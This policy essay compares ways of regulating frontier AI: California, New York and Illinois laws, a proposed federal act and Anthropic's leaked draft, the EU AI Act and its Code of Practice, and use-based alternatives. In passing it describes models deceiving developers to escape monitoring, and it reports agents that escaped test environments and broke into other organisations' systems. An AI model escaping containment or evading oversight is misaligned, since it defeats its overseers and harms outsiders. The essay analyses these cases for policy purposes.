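Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier developers, require them to report what they are building, and enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Of these measures, American states have mostly enacted reporting requirements.

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, went further. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", to remain able to shut a model down completely, and to be audited every year. It would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. A developer whose violation caused harm could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and more for a repeat offence.

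Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection identifies a real gap, but it is an odd reason to reject the bill, since leaving large models unregulated does nothing about the small ones. The second is an objection made by people who would rather regulate how AI is used.

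Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* from a group of experts, and Wiener introduced a much lighter bill based on its recommendations. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what the bill requires. A large developer, defined by training computation and revenue, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a model can escape or be stolen before any customer sees it. Employees who work on these risks get legal protection if they report a danger.

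New York's RAISE Act changed substantially between its passage in June 2025 and its final form. CSIS reports that the legislature's first version required outside evaluation and that the signed text dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept such a requirement in SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

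| Measure | Status | Main duties of large developers | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care against critical harms; keep the ability to shut models down | Yearly audit |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must say how far it used them |
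| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Bill in Congress | Publish model information; manage and keep assessing risks; report incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Required, with standards for the evaluators |

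SB 53 requires a developer to write its own safety framework and keep to it, but does not set how safe its models must be. A company that promised not to release a model with some dangerous capability would break the law by releasing it. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, though it does not show that disclosure will be enough.

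The fines are small. Legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million as they narrowed the bill. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the version the legislature passed in 2025. In both states the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. A company that takes these laws seriously will probably do so for other reasons, such as its reputation or the risk that an injured person's lawyer could use a broken public promise against it.

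### What counts as catastrophic

SB 1047 set its threshold at mass casualties, which it did not define by a number, or $500 million in damage. SB 53 is more exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

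- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally chose a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the amended RAISE Act follows California's definition. According to CSIS, the current state bills, including Illinois's, set casualty thresholds between 50 and 100 and a damage threshold of more than $1 billion. All of them cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control.

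An attack that killed 60 people would pass the casualty threshold in the California definition, but whether it counted would depend on the method. It would count if the killers used a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent, but not if they used rifles and a chatbot helped them plan the route, because the model would have done none of the things the definition lists. Nor would it count if the model only repeated instructions that were publicly available in much the same form. This exception builds the idea of marginal risk into the law.

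In the second case, criminals use AI to steal $200 million in a wave of frauds. This would not meet the definition, even though stolen money is a loss of property and the definition mentions theft by false pretences. The amount is only a fifth of what the law requires, and thousands of separate frauds are hard to describe as a single incident. The criminals also direct the model, whereas the law requires conduct without meaningful human oversight. For these last two reasons, a $2 billion wave would probably not qualify either, but a single autonomous system that stole $2 billion from a bank would.

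The third case is a screening program that unlawfully rejects a million job applicants because of their age or race. It affects far more people than the other two but is the furthest from meeting the definition. Nobody dies, lost wages are not obviously damage to property, and discrimination is not among the listed kinds of conduct. Losses of $2,000 per applicant, or $2 billion in total, would not change this.

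Supporters of the narrow position can defend all three results. The police already investigate shootings and frauds, and anti-discrimination law already forbids the screening. The definition covers the kind of disaster that a frontier developer might make possible and that nobody else is well placed to prevent. This defence depends on those other laws working, however, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that anti-discrimination law is failing. The EU's rules for the most capable models are broader, and CSIS notes that they also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

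Under this definition, a developer has to assess and manage a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Some of the duties also begin well below 50 casualties. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" if it loses control of a frontier model and a single person is injured. It must also report one if a model deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been harmed.

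### The fight over a federal law

Companies dislike following different rules in different states, and Congress has been considering a single national law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill on frontier developers. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the broader Great American AI Act. The bill would cover companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, but not start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

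The FRONTIER Act would mandate independent audits nationwide, which neither California nor New York requires. It would also override the frontier laws of those two states and Illinois, replacing Illinois's own audits with federal ones. For people who hold the narrow position, this exchange is attractive if the federal duties are strong and Congress keeps them up to date, but if the duties are weak, the Act would stop the states from doing better.

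Anthropic offered lawmakers a different text, a confidential draft bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

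The draft drew angry headlines, including Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), and critics accused Anthropic of setting an acceptable body count. Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because the threshold concerns deaths that officials expect, and the government can act before anyone dies. Civic Shout's *Tell Congress*, a petition against the draft, concedes this but objects that officials should not have to predict a disaster of that size before they can prevent it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the figure from California law, that the figure did not absolve anyone of liability, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

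The general defence of a threshold is that it only marks where special duties begin. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but this doesn't mean the government approves of laundering $9,000. This is a good defence of SB 53, because a developer whose model helps to kill ten people can still face a lawsuit, and the 50-person figure mainly determines which risks the developer's safety framework must address.

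The defence works less well for Anthropic's draft, where the same number limits what the government may do. Officials who were sure that a model was about to help someone kill 40 people with a biological weapon could not obtain a blocking order under the draft. Cimino said that the government would keep its export controls and other national-security powers. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government used an export directive to deny two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, to people who were not US citizens. But such an order would not stop an American attacker.

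The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. Publishing a model's weights could let someone build a pathogen two years later, and a court might well decide that this danger was not imminent. By the time the danger became imminent, the weights would be on thousands of computers. The case for regulating developers depends on acting before release, so a power to block only imminent dangers would miss those for which it is most needed.

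Critics also objected to the procedure. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

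Anthropic defends the court hearing on the grounds that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. This is a fair concern, since a government could threaten a ban to punish a company it disliked. Cimino compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that frontier models require at least as much speed because some mistakes would be permanent. A short emergency suspension followed by a prompt hearing would largely address both concerns, although even a few weeks of wrongful suspension could be costly for a company.

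Anthropic has promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording and says it wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. Another problem, according to Hashim's report, is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden, only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules, however quickly models improved.

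## The case for regulating harms to rights and society as well

A screening program that unlawfully rejected a million job applicants would fall outside the American frontier laws. People who want to regulate harms to rights and society think this makes those laws too narrow. They argue that AI systems already harm people's rights, that the victims usually have little say over who uses the systems, and that a harm spread across a million people can still be serious. Few of them object to rules about bioweapons, but they want the law to cover these other harms too.

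### Harms to people who did not choose the system

This position predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that companies were building ever larger language models without considering whom they might harm. Text from the internet over-represents some people's views. GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Bender and Gebru also described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. He had not chosen the software and could not correct the mistake before the police acted on it.

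Job applicants, tenants and benefit claimants often cannot choose the AI systems used to assess them. An employer buys the screening tool, so a rejected applicant cannot switch to a fairer vendor. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, centres on this point and argues that companies and governments use AI on people at least as much as people use it themselves. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the White House work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding document that lists protections such as freedom from algorithmic discrimination, an explanation of automated decisions and access to a human who can reconsider them. These protections apply to each individual, so a harm does not have to cause a minimum number of casualties to be covered.

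The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how serious a harm spread across many people can be. Tax officials, relying partly on risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The software was far simpler than general-purpose AI, and harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, but a law limited to deaths and billion-dollar incidents would probably not have covered the case.

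General-purpose models could make such harms worse because so many products depend on the same few models. Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half its applicants. If the employers use unrelated methods, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use tools built on one model, and the tools score her CV in the same way, the chance is 1 in 2, and no employer can see that the other nine have rejected her. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how a biased model can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A developer can test for a bias in the weights without knowing how its model will be used, and it is often the only company able to remove one. This partly answers the argument that a developer cannot know what a warehouse in Ohio will do with its model.

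One weakness of this position is that deaths are irreversible, unlike lost wages, which an employer can repay. A legislature therefore has some reason to deal with mass death first. Another weakness is that "harm to society" is vague. Campaigners use it for energy consumption, market concentration and declining trust in the news, and testing a model before release would reveal little about most of these. The case is strongest for discrimination, privacy violations and sexual images, which have identifiable victims with recognised rights.

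### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main law based on this position. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, though the EU has postponed those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest. It also regulates general-purpose models directly. Every company that puts one on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Companies whose models have "systemic risk" have much heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

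Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, and each part of it matters:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Another clause defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, which may explain the commercial wording.
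- That impact can come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so regulators need not wait for harm to occur.
- The effects can be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. There is no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.
- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

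A bad instruction that one shop gives its chatbot would not meet the last condition, but a bias that hundreds of products inherit from the same model could. The million rejected applicants might therefore count under European law, but only if the risk was also specific to frontier capabilities, which is the subject of most of the legal argument.

Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, easier access to weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. It also lists harm to democratic processes, disinformation, harmful bias and discrimination, and violations of privacy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

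Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. California's list of reportable incidents has no equivalent to the breaches of rights law.

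### How the Code of Practice selects risks

Article 55 does not specify what a provider should test for or how. The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral supported the Code, but Meta refused to sign it.

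Appendix 1 starts with the five broad types of risk listed in Article 3(65): risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society in general. A developer must look for risks of all five types, considering what its model can do, what it tends to do (such as inventing facts) and how much oversight users will have over it. The developer then judges whether each risk fits the legal definition. It also considers features such as how fast the harm would spread, how hard it would be to reverse and whether a few people could cause it.

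Four risks do not depend on the developer's judgement, because every signatory must assess them:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
2. Loss of control
3. Cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
4. Harmful manipulation

For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. It may release the model only if all the risks are acceptable. Much depends on the developer's good faith because it chooses the limits itself, although it cannot quietly relax them just before a launch.

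A signatory that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would clearly break its commitment, but one that considered discrimination and decided it was not a systemic risk might well comply.

### The missing rights

Earlier drafts of the Code required everyone to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Tech Policy Press reported that the third draft, in March 2025, moved this risk to an optional list. The list also contained child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and threats to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), published by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), is a joint letter from civil society organisations to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. It objected that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights and the two kinds of sexual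 imagery to voluntary measures.

The drafters' reason, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that other companies put general-purpose models to many uses the developer knows nothing about, and that those companies should answer for applications that violate rights. This makes sense when an employer tells a model to prefer young applicants. It is less convincing when a model is biased whichever employer uses it, or when it generates sexual images of children. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate such images. Harmful manipulation also depends heavily on what other companies do with a model, yet the drafters made it compulsory for developers to address that risk.

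Timing further weakens the drafters' reason. The Act requires the users of some high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, but this duty begins only in December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission was still consulting on a template for the assessment in November 2026. Until the duty begins, victims of a biased hiring tool have to rely on older laws against discrimination.

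The final Code was a compromise that left rights off the compulsory list but required developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The human-rights group WITNESS called the final text a significant step but complained of closed-door meetings with industry. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers or regulators will in practice pay much attention to anything outside the four specified risks.

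Limited disclosure makes the problem worse. CSET notes that signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances, such as when a model may be riskier than those already on the EU market. A developer's staff can test whether a model helps with nerve agents, and there are good reasons to keep those results private. But discrimination often comes to light because outsiders compare how a system treats different groups, and they need information to do that.

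### Must a systemic risk be new?

The drafters also had a legal reason for the short list. In a statement reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting group wrote that the Act's definition of systemic risk centers on a link to frontier capabilities. They had assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. On this view, a harm that older models cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however serious.

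CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this interpretation narrow because it attributes the risk to the most advanced capabilities. CDT relies on Recital 110, which names bias, discrimination and privacy. This is reasonable, since legislators presumably did not list examples that could never qualify. But the definition includes the words "specific to", and a recital cannot override them.

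Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read those words. If a category of risk has to be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. If the *level* of risk has to be significantly higher in advanced models, biological weapons qualify when a frontier model gives an attacker much more help than an older one. If advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if other models have it too, ordinary text generation would count, along with the discrimination and false statements that come with it.

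They would like a more open definition but conclude that the second reading is correct as the law stands. It fits the Commission's guidelines and the Act's use of computing power and benchmarks to identify advanced models. If they are right, the drafters followed the Act fairly closely, and critics need to persuade legislators to change the Act. The second reading is also a form of the marginal-risk test, with older models as the comparison. It works tolerably well for weapons, but for discrimination it can, oddly, exclude a harm from the definition because the harm was already widespread.

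This reading still covers some rights harms. An agent that can interview applicants, research their pasts and reject them without supervision could discriminate in ways that an older chatbot could not, and its developer should then treat the added risk as systemic. But the reading would not cover simple image generators that undress people in photographs, although they have real victims. The EU has since dealt with those through a separate ban.

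The link to the frontier creates another problem, which Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. Suppose a model is among the most advanced when a thousand clinics adopt it, and better models appear a year later. It may then no longer count as having systemic risk, even though the clinics are still using it on the same patients. Hacker and colleagues sensibly propose separating two questions that the Act combines, whether a risk is systemic and which companies should have to address it. Legislators could still spare small firms the heavier duties because of cost, without implying that their models are harmless.

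They also criticise the reference to the "Union market", because an insult to human dignity may have no clear effect on trade. They suggest reading "market" to include the rights that EU law builds into it. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem by requiring online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. This duty does not depend on an effect on the market or on how advanced the product is. A duty to assess risks to rights is therefore workable in principle, but it may be harder to apply to developers of open-weight models, who may know nothing about who is running them, than to platforms, which can see what their users post.

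### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission (2026) says it prefers to try informal "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers.

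Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Further requests followed after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found the documents insufficient. Uuk recounts that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

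On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation would test the Act's limits. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover them. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the exemption still applied, Europe would have less control over escapes from a laboratory than over what a model does for customers, even though both can harm outsiders.

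The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. But the questions officials have since described publicly concern security, outside evaluation, monitoring and loss of control. This was a reasonable place to start after agents had broken into real companies, but critics of the short list had predicted this focus. The Commission took its best-known action on a rights harm from generative AI under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into the social network X after sexualised images made with X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

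### What other countries chose

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. Companies that train models with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Separate duties cover "high-impact" uses that can affect people's safety or basic rights, such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

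China's AI rules began with content and social order. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services prohibit output that incites subversion of state power and require companies to prevent discrimination and protect personal information. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. A voluntary framework, revised in 2025, also covers risks from weapons and loss of control. The Chinese rules show the danger of a category as broad as "harm to society", which a government can use both to protect job applicants and to suppress criticism of itself. European law limits this danger by tying many of its duties to rights that people can enforce against the state.

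Most other governments have chosen softer measures. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered system capabilities. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers.

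Qiao and colleagues found a similar weakness in their assessment of 24 countries. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

People in countries without such duties may still benefit from the European ones. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each market, given the cost, so a safety measure built into the weights for Europe would probably reach everyone. But a company can cheaply give European regulators a full risk assessment and other governments very little. If a developer removed a bias to satisfy the EU, a job applicant in Nairobi might benefit from the fairer model too, but she would have no right to see the test results.

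## The case for regulating uses of AI and leaving models alone

A third group would mainly regulate whoever uses an AI system and require little of the company that trained the model. It would have the banking regulator punish a bank whose chatbot unlawfully turns down loans, and the police arrest a swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 rested partly on this view.

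Supporters disagree about what else governments should do. Some want to strengthen society's defences, so that a dangerous model does less damage wherever it comes from. Others would let private overseers certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits. Free-market think tanks and the Trump administration want a light national rule that stops each state from writing its own.

### Defending society instead of restricting models

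The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk study described earlier, made the case for stronger defences in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it. Businesses have to build products and reorganise their work around them, which gives governments and employers many chances to intervene.

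Criminals can use AI without waiting for businesses to reorganise, so the argument about misuse rests on a different claim, that the information a model receives usually doesn't show whether a request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who wants an employee's password and uses software to collect personal details from social media, pick a target and prompt a model to write a persuasive email. Nothing the model receives shows whether the email is for marketing or theft. Anderljung and colleagues made much the same observation and concluded that governments should act before a model's release. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and operating systems that limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

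Those who favor regulating uses apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. A terrorist with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They call this approach resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences to build models, bans on open weights and export controls on chips. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. If thousands of products depended on the same few models, one flaw would expose all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only researchers at those companies would have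 enough access to study the most capable models closely.

Their last objection is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard forecasts of AI catastrophe as such beliefs. This principle has some force against a ban but less against a duty to test whether models give advice on making nerve agents, because people who doubt that AI will ever escape control can still agree that such advice is dangerous.

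In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what they said about jobs but argued that the risks justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they suggest three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these signs a measure shows, the better its justification should be. A ban on open weights would show at least the first two.

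People who favor regulating uses of AI also point out that it is harder to limit the spread of AI than of nuclear weapons. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are public and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software on the grounds that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

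Narayanan and Kapoor still support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which together cover much of what SB 53 requires. They also see some value in testing models before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to licences, bans on open weights and other attempts to keep capabilities scarce.

#### Harms that nobody can undo

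The main objection is that resilience comes too late for some harms. Society can recover from a wave of fraud, but it cannot undo the deaths a pandemic causes. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that screening DNA orders happens before an attack and would also stop a terrorist who used a foreign model or a textbook. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders. Model safeguards and supplier screening can each catch people the other misses.

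Delay can also be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Suppose a new model can find security holes in hospital software, open models will match it in eight months, and hospitals need a year to repair the holes. Holding the model back from the public would cut the time hospitals are exposed from twelve months to four, provided they start repairs at once. If they do nothing, the restriction only postpones the attacks. This supports combining a temporary restriction with heavy spending on defence, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say they could accept.

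Advocates of resilience admit that governments have so far spent too little on it. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money and dozens of agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few AI companies takes far less coordination. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. A government that rejects rules for models and then fails to pay for defences would have neither form of protection, so the case for resilience depends on governments funding it.

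Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on markets to reward safety, and their evidence is mixed. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But they concede that nothing similar happened in social media, where it is hard to show that a product caused a harm. A biased hiring tool is more like social media, because its harm is less visible than a car crash and rejected applicants rarely find out what happened. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

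#### Harms that begin in the laboratory

Loss of control is harder to fit into a theory about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system pursues aims its makers did not intend, a speculative risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that ignored common sense would fail early. A system might behave well only until it gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with the help of other AI systems.

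The agents that escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems are a problem for this view. They did their damage during testing, so a law that covered only customers' uses of AI would have missed them. A defender of resilience could argue that stronger security at the victims might have kept the agents out, but the developers were running the agents and could have contained them more easily than every possible victim could have prepared for them.

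Open models and competition spread power, which helps if AI is a normal technology but would make a hostile superintelligence harder to contain. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges this difficulty and still recommends cautiously promoting both, while preparing to change course if the evidence changes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little human help. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that changed course after such a discontinuity might act too late.

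In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with past technologies. The critic still thinks the policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an unusually dangerous technology has even more reason not to slow its own defences. So a legislator can support resilience without accepting the forecast that AI will be continuous with past technologies.

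### Private overseers and protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, starts from existing law but does not think it is enough. He imagines agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police could pursue each fraud, but the developer might have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Ball therefore wants oversight of frontier developers, so his proposal is a compromise with people who want to regulate them.

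Ball is also wary of many rules about uses, some of which add to existing laws by making businesses complete risk assessments before anything has gone wrong. Ball's examples are Colorado's 2024 AI law and the EU's fundamental-rights assessments. Ball would prefer regulators to set measurable standards for each industry. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related complaint about labels such as "high-risk". Software that reads the text on a scanned CV and software that decides whom to reject are both used in hiring, but only the second can ruin an applicant's chances.

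Ball doubts that a central government regulator would do better. Lawyers, doctors and media companies all have reasons to slow down AI products that compete with them, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby. The government might also underfund it. Ball notes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had bipartisan support for restricting chip sales to China but lacked adequate funds and worked with outdated computers.

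The proposal would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission, which licenses several private oversight bodies. Each must have technical and legal expertise and show that it is independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these bodies. Nobody has to take part.
3. The private body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
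4. While certified, the developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this immunity if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of any that neglects its work.

Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply despite the immunity, so a certified developer could not use its certificate as a defence against a discrimination claim. It could also be sued if a model escaped during the developer's own testing and hurt someone. Ball would also accept a weaker immunity, such as one covering only incidents that caused less than $500 million in property damage. Above that threshold, the court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the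 victim proved otherwise.

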